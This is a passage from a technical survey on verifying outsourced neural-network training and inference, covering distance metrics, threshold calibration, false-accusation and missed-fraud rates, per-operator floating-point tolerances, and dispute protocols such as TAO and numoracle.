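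Jia and colleagues did not include altered runs in this comparison. Tampering may move the weights much less than training a new model does, so the table doesn't show which distance detects it best. The undivided distances are even harder to compare. Two unrelated ResNet-50 models, which have many more weights, were closer in l2 than two ResNet-20 models (58 against 71) but seven times farther apart in l1.

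In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) did include tampering. They trained a language model with 600 million weights on 128 workers, each of which handled some of the layers and passed its results on. Three in eight workers were attackers, who might send random noise, old values or values with flipped signs. The verifier compared each worker's results with a running average for the same layers instead of re-running the work. The spread among honest results therefore included differences between batches of data and was much wider than rounding noise.

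The four distances were the mean absolute difference (l1 divided by n), a squared l2 distance between vectors rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the share of entries with opposite signs, and the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares how values are distributed after random projections. In the table, precision is the share of flagged workers who were attackers, and recall is the share of attackers who were flagged. Without an attack, the final loss was 3.82.

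| Distance | Precision | Recall | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite signs | 42.9% | 83.3% | 8.88 |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 40.0% | 94.4% | 6.33 |
| Rescaled l2 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 10.27 |
| Mean absolute difference | 71.1% | 88.9% | 3.88 |
| All four | 83.7% | 92.3% | 3.83 |

Rescaled l2 had the best precision of any single distance, but it missed attacks that ruined the training, possibly because rescaling removes any change in a vector's mean or scale. The sliced Wasserstein distance caught the most attackers, but the few it missed still did serious damage. The number of attacks a distance detects is therefore a poor guide unless the verifier also knows how much harm the missed ones do.

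The result for all four distances combined is surprisingly good. Dolatabadi and colleagues flag a worker if any distance exceeds its threshold. If the data and thresholds were fixed, this rule would flag every honest worker that the sliced Wasserstein distance flags, so its precision could hardly exceed 41%. But each row comes from a separate training run, and the thresholds adjust during training. Attackers who get through corrupt the model, which probably makes honest workers look abnormal too. A verifier who re-runs a fixed computation shouldn't expect the same gain in precision.

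Karvonen and colleagues compared random projection of activations with Ong and colleagues' method, which uses the largest activation values. In their hardest test, random projection needed 7.25 bytes per token to match the accuracy that the largest-values method reached with 32.

### When to use several distances

A verifier needs several distances if no single one can catch every kind of tampering it expects. Ong and colleagues compare the 128 largest activations using three statistics: the number of values whose exponents differ and, for the remaining values, the mean and median differences in the fraction digits. They reject a result if any of the three exceeds its limit.

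Adding a hidden system prompt changed at least 67 of the 128 exponents, whereas honest bf16 runs had at most 28 mismatches. But when the provider computed in bf16 and the verifier in fp32, some runs had no exponent mismatches, so the exponent count would have missed those runs. The fraction digits made the reduced precision easy to detect, with a mean difference of at least 27,892 in these tests, compared with at most 180 between honest fp32 runs.

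The distances can also cover different parts of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) combines the l2 distance between logits with the mean absolute difference between activations. It uses only layers whose activations are distributed differently in the honest and altered models. This selection should help detect alterations the verifier has tried, but it may discard a layer where another alteration would show. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a broader comparison that uses the whole distribution of logit distances from a full-precision reference.

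A single score can be tuned to detect different problems by changing where it is capped. Karvonen and colleagues cap extreme token scores before averaging them. A cap at the 99.9th percentile of honest scores worked well for detecting quantization, but a cap at the 99.999th percentile was better for rare sampling bugs, because they produce only a few large scores, which a lower cap would hide.

Every added distance gives an honest run another chance to fail. If a verifier rejects a run that fails on any of m distances, and a share α of honest runs fails on each, it will reject at most mα of honest runs, or 4% for four distances at 1% each. To keep the total to at most 1%, the verifier can allow each distance 0.25%, which for a normally distributed distance raises the limit from 2.3 to 2.8 standard deviations above the average. Raising the limits this much is worthwhile if an added distance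 detects tampering that moves it by hundreds of standard deviations, but not if it nearly duplicates an existing distance.

When the same honest runs tend to fail several distance tests, the rate of false accusations is below mα. The verifier can estimate this rate directly by counting the honest runs that fail at least one test. Rejecting only when a run fails every test would reduce false accusations, but a prover could then pass by staying within one limit. Under either rule, the verifier should fix the list of distances before seeing the prover's result, because a verifier that chooses afterward from enough distances could make almost any honest run look suspicious.

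## Setting the threshold between false accusations and missed fraud

Once the verifier has chosen a distance, it needs a value for the tolerance δ. Suppose it wants to reject at most a share α of honest runs and accept at most a share β of tampered ones. Let F_h(δ) be the share of honest runs whose distance is at most δ, and F_t(δ) the same share for tampered runs. Both shares grow with δ, so the first requirement sets a lower limit on the threshold and the second sets an upper limit:

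δ_low = the smallest δ for which F_h(δ) ≥ 1 − α

δ_high = the largest δ for which F_t(δ) ≤ β.

A threshold can meet both requirements only if δ_low ≤ δ_high.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) prove in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that these limits exist when training updates vary continuously. Lemma 1 gives the lower limit and Lemma 2 gives the upper one. This holds for the l1, l2 and l∞ distances and for cosine distance. If the lower limit is below the upper one, the verifier should choose δ_low, which accepts the required share of honest runs and the least fraud.

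A verifier can't find the limits from the lemmas alone. The lemmas use distance from the average honest update, which nobody knows exactly, and the honest spread depends on the prover's hardware and software. Fang and colleagues therefore call constructing the best threshold an open problem. They also show that attackers can exploit a constant threshold that is too loose for some training steps.

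### An example with two distributions

Suppose honest distances are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and tampered distances with mean 1.6 and standard deviation 0.2. A verifier who accepts one false accusation per 10,000 honest runs must put the threshold 3.72 standard deviations above the honest mean, at 1.37. That is 1.14 standard deviations below the tampered mean, so 13% of tampered runs pass.

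If the verifier pools results from several kinds of hardware and this doubles the standard deviation of honest runs to 0.2, the threshold rises to 1.74. That is above the average for tampered runs, and 76% of them pass.

| Allowed false accusations | Threshold, honest sd 0.1 | Fraud missed | Threshold, honest sd 0.2 | Fraud missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.23 | 3.3% | 1.47 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.31 | 7.3% | 1.62 | 54% |
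| 1 in 10,000 | 1.37 | 13% | 1.74 | 76% |

If the verifier also wants to miss no more than 5% of fraud, the threshold can be at most 1.27. With an honest standard deviation of 0.1 and one false accusation in 10,000, it must be at least 1.37, so no threshold works. If the verifier allows one false accusation in 100, any threshold between 1.23 and 1.27 works. With the pooled hardware, no threshold works at any of the three rates in the table. The verifier would have to narrow the honest spread, for instance by calibrating each kind of hardware separately, or find a distance that separates the two groups better.

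These numbers depend heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution, because a rate of one in 10,000 is set by the far tail of the distribution. Without that assumption, the mean and standard deviation guarantee only that at most 1/(1 + k²) of values lie more than k standard deviations above the mean. For k = 3.72, that bound is 6.7%. To guarantee a rate of one in 10,000 for every honest distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the threshold would have to be 11.

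In practice, the distances between honest runs can have heavy tails. Ge and colleagues found that most training steps differed very little between a GPU and their reference processor, but a few differed by at least ten times as much, typically because the length of some example's gradient was right at the limit above which training shortens it. A single tolerance set for ordinary steps would reject honest runs at these rare steps, but loosening it enough to accept them would let a cheater deviate by that much at every step.

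They use two thresholds. The verifier first recomputes the step in fp32. If the difference exceeds a low threshold, the verifier recomputes the step in fp64 and compares the new difference with a separate threshold. Many of the rare steps that fail the first check do so only because of rounding in the verifier's own fp32 calculation, which the fp64 calculation removes. The verifier also limits how many steps may pass on the second check, because a cheater could trigger it on purpose.

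### What a calibration set can promise

A verifier rarely knows the honest distribution, so it estimates the threshold δ from n honest calibration runs. Suppose it sets δ to the largest distance among them. If the next honest run is exchangeable with these runs, meaning that every order of the n + 1 runs is equally likely, then each is equally likely to have the largest distance, and the new run exceeds δ with probability at most 1/(n + 1). *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives the general form of this argument, in which a new honest score is equally likely to take any rank among the old ones. The 1/(n + 1) bound is about 2% with 50 calibration runs, and reducing it to one in 10,000 takes 9,999 runs.

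This probability is an average over all the calibration sets the verifier might have drawn, so the rate for the set it did draw may be higher. If the true rate of false accusations is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent honest runs is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.3% and n = 1,000, that chance is about 5%. Yao and colleagues ran their procedure on 1,000 honest inputs for each model and saw no false disputes, so at 95% confidence the true rate for each model could still be as high as about 0.3%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 honest runs without a false accusation.

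With more runs than the minimum, the verifier can set the threshold below the largest honest distance. For a target false accusation rate of 0.1% and 10,000 runs, the natural choice is the tenth-largest distance. According to *FARE* (2026), which describes a method for catching companies that secretly swap image generators, the true rate at such a threshold follows a Beta distribution. In this case, it has a 95% chance of lying between 0.048% and 0.171%.

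A verifier who wants 95% confidence that the false-accusation rate is below 0.1% needs a stricter rule. *VoteAlign* (2026), which detects manipulated images, uses the Neyman–Pearson rule. This rule sets the threshold at the smallest observed distance that keeps the probability of exceeding the target rate at or below a chosen level. For 10,000 runs, this moves the threshold from the tenth-largest distance to the fifth-largest. To compare many thresholds before choosing one, a verifier can use the upper limit on the rate from *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021), which holds for all of them at once.

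Small samples also limit what a verifier can claim about missed fraud. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes a system that detects swapped language models. The system caught all 48 replays of an attack, but the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate starts at 92.6%, so it might still miss up to about one such attack in 14.

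### When a thousand runs count for fewer

All these calculations assume independent or exchangeable runs, but calibration runs often share a GPU, an input or a software version. Khazem (2026), in *Identities, Not Pairs*, studied the same problem in image matching, where a system decides whether two pictures show the same thing. Developers usually calibrate these systems on every pair of pictures that show different things, so one picture that resembles many others raises the similarity scores of many pairs together. When Khazem calculated a 95% confidence limit as if the pairs were independent, it failed in up to 55% of calibration sets instead of the intended 5%.

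Comparisons between computing set-ups have the same structure. One unusual set-up among thirty affects 29 of the pairs. A verifier who has made 1,000 runs on each of ten GPU types still has only ten examples of how types differ. Even if a new type were exchangeable with the old ones, its typical distance would have a 1 in 11 chance (9%) of exceeding all ten earlier ones.

### Safety factors

Many verifiers multiply the largest honest difference they have measured by a safety factor. Yao and colleagues use a factor of 3, as does *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks outsourced training by comparing gradients. Nguyen and colleagues use 10. A safety factor helps with honest runs more extreme than those in the calibration set, but a verifier cannot derive a rate of false accusations from it.

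A tolerance set by multiplying the largest value in a sample is also unstable. Nguyen and colleagues' verifiers for one type of image classifier all used the same factor, but their tolerances ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. The strictest would reject a segment whose reported endpoint was off by 6% of the distance the weights had moved, while the loosest would accept one that was off by 80%.

Multiplying the largest honest distance by a factor works especially badly when honest distances are far from zero but vary little. In the example with two distributions, the largest of 50 honest distances would be about 1.22. Tripling it would put the threshold at about 3.7, ten standard deviations above the average tampered run, so practically all the fraud would pass. The threshold of 1.37 corresponds to a factor of only 1.12. In such cases the verifier should add a multiple of the standard deviation instead.

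Yao and colleagues tested how much a larger factor helps an attacker by trying to change a model's prediction through small alterations that stayed within the tolerance at every operator. No attack succeeded at a factor of 1, 2 or 3. For the language model Qwen3-8B, however, the average attack closed 3–4% of the gap between the original token and the target token at a factor of 1, and 9–11% at a factor of 3. None of the 1,000 honest runs led to a false dispute even at a factor of 1, so this test can't show how much a larger factor protects honest provers.

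According to *Trusting What You Cannot See*, meaningful tampering with a model's weights causes differences several orders of magnitude larger than ordinary recomputation error. A verifier looking only for fraud of that size could use a generous factor, such as 10, and miss little. Choosing the factor is harder when the alteration is small enough to resemble rounding error.

### Extrapolating the tail

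Extreme-value theory offers a way to estimate rates that are too low to observe. The verifier picks a high cut-off, such as the 99th percentile of honest distances, and looks at how far the larger distances exceed it. For many distributions, these excesses approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, in which the probability that an excess is larger than y is

(1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ).

The scale s and the shape ξ come from the data. A negative ξ means the tail has an upper limit, while a positive ξ means very large values are more common than in a normal distribution.

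Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, used this method to detect hardware faults in bf16 matrix products on one type of GPU, the Tesla T4. The detector adds up each row of the product, calculates the same sum another way from the input matrices, and compares the two. Khosla wanted at most one false alarm per million products of 4,096 rows each, so only about one row in 4 billion could exceed the threshold by chance. The calibration set contained 79.9 million rows from fault-free products, so the threshold had to cover events about 50 times rarer than could be observed directly in the calibration set.

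The fit gave a threshold of 3.14 × 10^-6. Starting from the 99.9th percentile instead of the 99th gave 3.34 × 10^-6, about 6% higher. The two fits disagreed more about where the tail ends, at 3.74 × 10^-6 or 4.60 × 10^-6. The calculation also assumes that errors in different rows are independent, which Khosla confirmed near the 99th percentile but could not check in the far tail.

Khosla's fit may underestimate the tail, so fault-free products may exceed the threshold more often than the target rate of one in a million. The largest value was 2.68 × 10^-6 in one set of 500 fault-free products and 3.25 × 10^-6 in another set of 2,000. The threshold lies between these two maxima, which Khosla finds reassuring, but this means that at least one product in the larger set exceeded it. At the target rate, that would happen in only about one in 500 sets of that size.

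A better estimate of the tail would not have made the detector much more sensitive. At the fitted threshold, it caught 304 of 400 single-bit errors in the exponent and flagged none of the 600 tests with errors in the lowest fraction bits. Lowering the threshold to 2.68 × 10^-6 raised these counts to only 320 and 3. Most of the missed errors were smaller than the rounding noise in honest runs.

Khosla also found a programming mistake that could occur in any verifier. Some corrupted results gave a distance d that wasn't finite. In standard floating-point arithmetic, every "greater than" comparison with the special value "not a number" (NaN) is false, so a program that rejects only when d > δ will accept a result whose distance is NaN. The program should accept a result only when d is finite and at most δ.

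### Testing the threshold on new runs

A threshold nearly always looks better on the runs used to set it than on new ones. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, gives an example from AI workflows that chain language model calls, searches and other tools. The same question can produce differently worded answers, so Alimoğlu compares the meaning of two answers by the distance between their embeddings, rather than comparing the raw numbers behind them. The variation between honest runs therefore comes mainly from random word choice and is much larger than rounding noise, but the calibration problem is the same.

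In an early version of the study, Alimoğlu chose a threshold of 0.359 using the same pairs of answers used to score it, and it seemed to separate honest and divergent answers perfectly. The program had also picked up settings from the machine it ran on, which changed the prompt and made some honest answers differ for reasons unrelated to the workflow.

Alimoğlu fixed the prompt, calibrated a new threshold of 0.608 on 15 questions and tested it on 15 others. The threshold accepted 44 of 45 honest pairs and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions. The two groups' scores overlapped between 0.577 and 0.651, so no threshold could have separated them perfectly. The 45 honest pairs came from 15 questions, one of which produced the single false rejection. Counting questions instead of pairs widens the 95% interval for the false rejection rate from between 0.4% and 12% to between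 1.2% and 30%.

Su and colleagues calibrated their tolerance on the first 100 steps of training runs, without a safety factor, and tested it on the next 3,000 steps of the same runs. Across language, image and text-classification models, at most 0.433% of honest steps failed. They also tested tolerances on set-ups not used in calibration, with a safety factor of 3 and 1,000 new intervals. Switching among three GPUs caused no false rejections. A tolerance calibrated on one set of mathematics problems rejected 1.1% of honest intervals from a general instruction dataset, but a tolerance calibrated on the instruction dataset rejected none from the mathematics problems.

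The test runs should therefore differ from the calibration runs in the ways a real prover's run might. Nguyen and colleagues did this for a separate check on gradient statistics that doesn't re-run the computation. They chose settings that rejected fewer than 5% of honest runs for two random seeds, then tried them with a third. With the third seed, the average rejection rates for three types of network were 5.2%, 6.7% and 9.6%. Most of the excess came from one verifier per network type whose single reference run was unusual, so Nguyen and colleagues suggest calibrating on several reference runs.

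For most of their models, Ge and colleagues calculate the probability of rejecting an honest run from the same runs that set the thresholds, and they call these figures checks on the calibration, not estimates for future runs. They test the thresholds on only one run not used to set them, a language model run with a new seed that they registered after fixing the thresholds. The calculated probability of rejecting it was below 4 × 10^-100. That figure accounts only for the random choice of which steps to check in that run and does not account for how much another honest run might differ.

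If a verifier adjusts the threshold after seeing the test results, the test runs become part of the calibration set, and the verifier needs new runs for the next test.

### An adversary has no fixed distribution

The upper limit δ_high depends on F_t, the distribution of tampered distances. Lemma 2 assumes that such a distribution exists, and in the example it had a mean of 1.6. A verifier can measure F_t for a particular attack, but a prover who knows the threshold can choose a different attack. The 13% rate of missed fraud therefore applies only to provers who cheat in the way the verifier tested.

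In Alimoğlu's held-out test, detection depended heavily on the choice of attack. Answers to the wrong question were easy to detect. But when the dishonest party gave a confident false answer to the right question, the threshold of 0.608 caught only 2 of 29 cases, even with five re-runs each. More re-runs didn't help because they only give a more precise estimate of a distance that is already below the threshold.

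Alimoğlu also tried setting a threshold for each case from the spread among the verifier's own five re-runs. This rule caught 19 of the 29 false answers and rejected none of 15 honest ones. The best constant threshold that also rejected no honest answers caught 9. The rule still caught an attacker designed to beat it in 11 of 15 cases, partly because the verifier makes its re-runs after the attacker has committed to an answer. But with three re-runs, the rule rejected 3 of the 15 honest answers, because three re-runs give a poor estimate of the spread.

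Since the verifier can't list every attack, it should name the smallest change worth catching and check whether the threshold catches it. Suppose honest distances are normal with standard deviation σ, and tampering adds a fixed amount to the distance without changing its spread. To keep false accusations to a share α and missed fraud to a share β, that amount must be at least

(z_α + z_β) · σ,

where z_α is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability α. For one false accusation in 10,000 and 5% missed fraud, this is (3.72 + 1.64)σ, or 5.4σ. With σ = 0.1, the verifier can reliably catch changes that add 0.54 to the distance, and with σ = 0.2 only those that add 1.07. If smaller changes matter, it needs a narrower honest spread, a more sensitive distance or evidence from many comparisons.

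Nguyen and colleagues work backwards from the weakest attack to set the threshold for their check on gradient statistics. The statistic is the square of the average gradient entry divided by the average squared entry. If a prover flips the sign of a share s of the entries, the average is multiplied by 1 − 2s while the squares stay the same, so the statistic falls to (1 − 2s)² of its honest value. Flipping 10% of the signs leaves 64% of that value, and flipping 30% leaves 16%. The verifier rejects runs whose statistic is below 40% of the value it computes itself, which should catch flips of more than 14–18% of the signs, depending on the network. In the experiments, the check caught every run with 30% or more of the signs flipped. At 10%, it caught no runs for two types of network and 29% of runs for the third.

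*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) reports how much an attacker could change the output of a matrix product while staying within the check's tolerance. On an H200, the limit is 0.1% of the output in fp16 and 0.5% in an 8-bit format. Whether a change of 0.5% is worth catching depends on what an attacker could do with it.

Su and colleagues state that their system targets only deviations that push gradients outside the tolerance. To test whether smaller deviations could do damage, they built an attack that stays inside the tolerance while trying to change the model's answers to chosen inputs, and it never succeeded. This is useful evidence about one strong attack, but another might exploit the same tolerance more effectively.

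Ge and colleagues instead limit the total deviation that can pass through the tolerance, whatever strategy the prover uses and even if the deviations look nothing like honest ones. They measure this total in multiples of the maximum length that training allows for one example's gradient. When the verifier secretly checks a tenth of the steps in one language model's training run, the total has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 5.48. The limit doesn't determine how much a deviation of that size could change the model, which Ge and colleagues estimate only experimentally, from the attacks they tried.

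## Tolerances for each operator and layer

Even within one number format, honest error varies widely between operators, the tensor-level steps that make up a network. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) measured how far the outputs of correct kernels on an RTX 3060 differed from a 64-bit reference. In fp32, these errors justified a tolerance of 1.8 × 10^-7 for ELU, a simple activation function, and 9.2 × 10^-4 for a matrix product, about 5,000 times as much. A verifier that used one tolerance for every operator would have to make it loose enough for the matrix product, which would let a prover alter ELU's output by thousands of times its honest error.

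### Why honest error differs between operators

ELU acts on one number at a time, so each output involves only a few roundings. The error of a matrix product, however, grows with the length of its sums and is large relative to the result where terms cancel.

Normalization layers magnify errors far more in some rows than in others. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a row of activations and divides by the row's standard deviation. Suppose a row's values are close to 1,000, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Neighbouring fp32 numbers in that range are 0.00006 apart, so a single rounding can shift the mean by 0.00003, and dividing by 0.01 turns this into an error of about 0.003. In a row of values around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, a single rounding causes an error of less than 10^-7.

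Softmax and several activation functions need exponentials, which GPUs often approximate. Triton's default version of exp(x) multiplies x by a constant and then uses a fast, approximate instruction for powers of 2. Rounding the product alone causes a relative error of about u|x| in exp(x). Shi allows a relative error of 4u for an accurate library and (4 + 2|x|)u for Triton's version, which comes to 44u at x = −20.

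The right tolerance also depends on how often a kernel rounds to 16 bits, which may vary between correct versions of the same operator. For example, Liger-Kernel, a library of kernels for training language models, lets users choose whether RMSNorm applies the layer's weights in bf16 or fp32. A specification that names only the operator would permit either.

An error of a given size does more harm in some operators than in others. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization*, added random errors of up to 0.01 to every output of one operator in Gemma-4-12B, a language model running in fp16, and gave it 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Errors in the normalization after attention changed 73.6% of the answers, errors in the linear layers changed 3.7%, and errors in the final layer, which produces the logits, changed none.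 These figures partly reflect the size of each operator's output, since an error of 0.01 is tiny relative to a logit of 20 but may be large relative to the values in an earlier layer. Khosla cites experiments in which operators followed by a normalization were especially sensitive, because one large error distorts the mean and variance used to rescale the whole row. Tolerances need to be stricter for more sensitive operators, but they must still allow for the differences between honest runs.

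### How fixed tolerances fail

Programmers face a similar problem when they test a new GPU kernel against an existing one. Most use the atol + rtol rule with tolerances picked by hand, and Shi collected examples of how this goes wrong.

Some tolerances are too loose to catch much. A test of vLLM's kernels for Mamba2, a type of language model, set both the absolute and relative tolerances to 0.5 and checked only one output channel. It missed a memory error that corrupted results. A test in Liger-Kernel has an absolute tolerance of 10,000.

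Sometimes the reference is less accurate than the kernel being tested. In one gradient calculation, the exact answer was about 0.0014649. Liger-Kernel returned 0.0014648 but failed the test because the reference, PyTorch's bf16 version, returned 0.0018158, which is 24% too high. PyTorch's default tolerances rejected 24% of all correct Liger-Kernel runs in the study. A verifier could likewise reject an honest result if its re-run is less accurate than the prover's computation.

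The right tolerance also depends on the input. For the kernel that computes RMSNorm's gradients in bf16, correct versions needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on normally distributed inputs, but 0.125 on rows whose mean square was close to zero. A single tolerance that accepts every correct run on both would be 20 times wider than the normally distributed inputs require.

Fixed tolerances tend to get looser over time. Shi searched the histories of 11 kernel libraries for changes to test tolerances and found 125 apparent loosenings and 70 apparent tightenings. A check of 40 of each confirmed 35 loosenings and 25 tightenings. At those rates, developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. A verifier's tolerances could also loosen over time if the verifier widens them after every complaint from an honest prover.

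Wang and colleagues put 1,160 published kernels into 13 models. Each kernel had passed a fixed test with a tolerance of 10^-4 in fp32 or 10^-2 in 16-bit formats. In 55% of 2,739 trials, at least one of the model's outputs changed. Most of these changes were harmless. Accuracy moved by at most half a percentage point in 94.7% of trials, and where few outputs changed, nearly all the changes were between options the model had scored almost equally. But the worst kernel cut Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy from 67.0% to 5.5%. Two of the three accepted kernels for that model's final layer gave infinite or undefined scores on 840 of 1,000 questions. The test inputs had evidently not triggered this failure, but a verifier who compares results on the prover's actual inputs would catch it.

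### Measured thresholds for every operator

A better approach is to set each operator's tolerance from the error measured in honest runs. Sarkar records the largest error in each correct run, takes the 95th percentile of these and multiplies it by 1.5, separately for each operator and number format. In the examples listed, these tolerances were 7 to 2,184 times tighter than the hand-picked ones. In tests of seven faulty kernels, they raised the share of runs caught from 73.2% to 82.4%, but false alarms rose from none to 20 in 1,882 correct runs. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes a similar rule for checking attention, with a tolerance of twice the largest difference in honest fp16 runs.

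Sarkar used only one type of GPU, so those tolerances don't account for differences between GPU types. Yao and colleagues designed TAO for a market in which providers use many kinds of hardware. They ran 50 inputs per model on four GPUs (the RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100) and recorded the output of every operator. For each operator, input and pair of GPUs, they calculated the absolute and relative difference in every element of the output.

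The shape of an output can change with the input, so they could not set a limit for each position. Instead, they sorted the differences and read off 23 percentiles, from the smallest difference through the median to the largest. At each percentile, they took the maximum over all inputs and GPU pairs and multiplied it by 3. For absolute differences, the threshold at percentile p is therefore

τ(p) = 3 · max Q_p(|y_a − y_b|),

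where y_a and y_b are the operator's outputs on two GPUs, and Q_p is the pth percentile over their elements. Relative differences have their own thresholds. An output passes only if it stays within both sets at every percentile.

Suppose an operator's calibrated difference is 10^-6 at the median and 2 × 10^-5 at the maximum. The thresholds are then 3 × 10^-6 and 6 × 10^-5. A prover who shifts every element by 10^-5 stays well below the threshold for the maximum but exceeds the one for the median.

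Yao and colleagues tested whether 50 inputs were enough by tracking the median of each percentile as they added inputs. For nine in ten operators, the median drifted by at most 5% over the last few inputs, and leaving out any one input moved it by at most 2%. But the thresholds depend on the largest of the 50 values, and a stable median is little help in predicting how far the next input's value might exceed that maximum.

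None of the 1,000 honest inputs per model caused a dispute, even without the safety factor, which is better than the calibration would suggest. If the test runs had varied as much as the calibration runs, about 20 of the 1,000 should have exceeded the largest of 50 earlier values. The GPUs in the test runs may have differed less than the noisiest pair in the calibration. A dispute also starts only when the final output exceeds its thresholds, so the test provides little evidence about the thresholds for the thousands of operators inside the network.

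### TAO's derived bounds

TAO also has a theoretical error bound for each common operator, based on the worst-case and probabilistic formulas for sums. Softmax shows how the bound follows a calculation through its steps. For scores x_1 to x_n, the kernel computes

m = max(x), z_i = x_i − m, e_i = exp(z_i), S = e_1 + … + e_n, y_i = e_i / S.

Write ε with a subscript for the largest error in each quantity, and γ̃ for the probabilistic factor for adding n numbers with λ = 4. The template is

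ε_z ≤ u(|x_i| + |m|)

ε_e ≤ e_i · ε_z + 2u · e_i

ε_S ≤ γ̃ · S + (1 + γ̃) · (the sum of all the ε_e)

ε_y ≤ ε_e / S + e_i · ε_S / S² + u · y_i.

After the first line, each bound combines the error from earlier steps with the new rounding error. For 4,097 scores between −20 and 20 in fp32, the subtraction contributes up to 40u, and the exponential raises the relative error to 42u. The addition contributes another 256u, so the relative error of S is at most about 298u. The result can be off by up to 42u + 298u + u = 341u, or about 0.002% of its value, with three quarters of that coming from the addition. The 2u for the exponential assumes an accurate library. A kernel that uses Triton's faster version might exceed this bound when the scores are far apart, so the specification has to define which exponential the prover may use.

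Templates for 35 other operators work the same way. In Qwen3-8B, most bounds were between 10^-3 and 10^-2, while the measured differences were between 10^-6 and 10^-5, in line with the gap of 100 to 1,000 times found in transformers. In ResNet-152, an image classifier, the bounds and measured differences were both around 10^-5, so measuring tightened the tolerances much less.

Yao and colleagues tested all three kinds of tolerance with attacks that try to change a prediction while staying within tolerance at every operator. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded. The ranges cover groups of target predictions, from ones the model had nearly made to very unlikely ones.

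| Model | Measured thresholds | Probabilistic bounds | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0% | 0% | 14.6–58.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0.6–2.4% | 6.4–12.6% |

For BERT-large, a text classifier, the worst-case bounds offered little protection, although no honest fp32 run that rounds to nearest could exceed them. A better attack might still succeed against the measured thresholds.

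### Narrowing a dispute to one operator

A change anywhere in the network can make a provider's final output exceed its thresholds. TAO locates the change through a series of exchanges between the provider and a challenger who has re-run the model. Before any of this, the model's owner publishes cryptographic fingerprints of the weights, the list of operators and the thresholds, so neither side can alter them during the dispute.

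The provider divides the network into consecutive parts and commits to the values that pass between them. The challenger re-runs the parts and names the first one whose output differs from the committed values by more than its measured thresholds. In naming that part, the challenger accepts everything before it, including the values that enter it. The provider then divides the named part again, and they repeat the process until one operator remains. The networks in the study had 1,000 to 5,000 operators, and dividing them in half each time took 11 to 13 rounds. Dividing BERT-large into 12 or more parts each time reduced the number of rounds to about 3. With halving, the challenger's total computation was 0.39 to 1.24 times that of running the model once.

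Both sides now agree on the operator and its inputs. If the provider's output is outside the theoretical bound, the provider loses. If it is inside, a small committee re-runs the operator and votes on whether the output is within the measured thresholds. Nobody has to trust the committee when the output is outside the bound, and the committee can catch smaller changes that stay within it.

The measured thresholds are probably wider than the final committee vote requires. Yao and colleagues calibrated them on complete runs, in which each operator's output also reflects differences from earlier layers. The committee starts from agreed inputs, so honest results for an operator can differ only through that operator's own rounding. Calibrating each operator on identical inputs would give tighter thresholds for the vote.

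All the tests ran in fp32, with TF32 and other fast approximations switched off, whereas most language models run in 16 bits or fewer. In bf16, two honest outputs can agree exactly in more than 99% of their elements, which makes the calibrated difference zero at every percentile up to the 99th. The thresholds at those percentiles are then zero whatever the safety factor, so a later honest run in which slightly more elements differ would fail. A version of TAO for bf16 would need a minimum threshold or a limit on the number of elements that differ.

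### Acceptance regions computed for each input

Shi's error-bound tool, numoracle, calculates a new tolerance for every element of every output. The user supplies a precision plan and a reference program, usually of fewer than 30 lines. Numoracle runs the program in 64-bit arithmetic on the same input as the kernel. For each value, it keeps a running estimate of the error that a correct kernel could have made by that point. Rows with a small mean square therefore get wider tolerances than ordinary rows.

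The tolerance for each element is

B = D + min(W, λR).

D covers errors for which the tool has only a maximum size, such as those from approximate exponentials and from tensor cores that cut off digits. W is the total of all the other rounding errors if they are as large as possible and have the same sign. R is smaller because independent errors partly cancel in it, although errors that come from the same rounding still add up in full. λ again depends on the number of outputs and the false-alarm rate the user allows.

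Numoracle also checks whether a correct kernel could have rounded to the stored number. Suppose the exact value is 1.905, the error before storage is at most 0.0001, and the kernel stores the result in bf16. The two nearest bf16 numbers are 1.8984 and 1.90625, and every value within that error rounds to 1.90625. A faulty kernel that truncates instead of rounding would store 1.8984. Its error of 0.0066 is within the usual allowance for bf16 rounding (u times the value, or 0.0074 here), but the rounding check rejects it. Near a rounding boundary, where honest runs can round either way, the check accepts both neighbours.

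Shi tested 13 operators from three kernel libraries in bf16, fp16 and fp32 on an A100 and a newer RTX PRO 6000. On each GPU, numoracle raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs. Of these, 30,000 used harmless variants of the kernels, such as ones with different block sizes or orders of addition. Shi also planted faults in the kernels, such as an extra rounding or a mask shifted by one position, and 124 of these affected the output. The table shows results on the RTX PRO 6000.

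| Tolerance | Correct runs rejected, ordinary inputs | Correct runs rejected, small row statistics | Faults caught, of 124 |
|---|---|---|---|
| numoracle | 0% | 0% | 116 |
| Formula based on number format and sum length | 18% | 0% | 83 |
| atol = rtol = 0.01 | 6% | 24% | 76 |
| PyTorch defaults | 34% | 47% | 59 |

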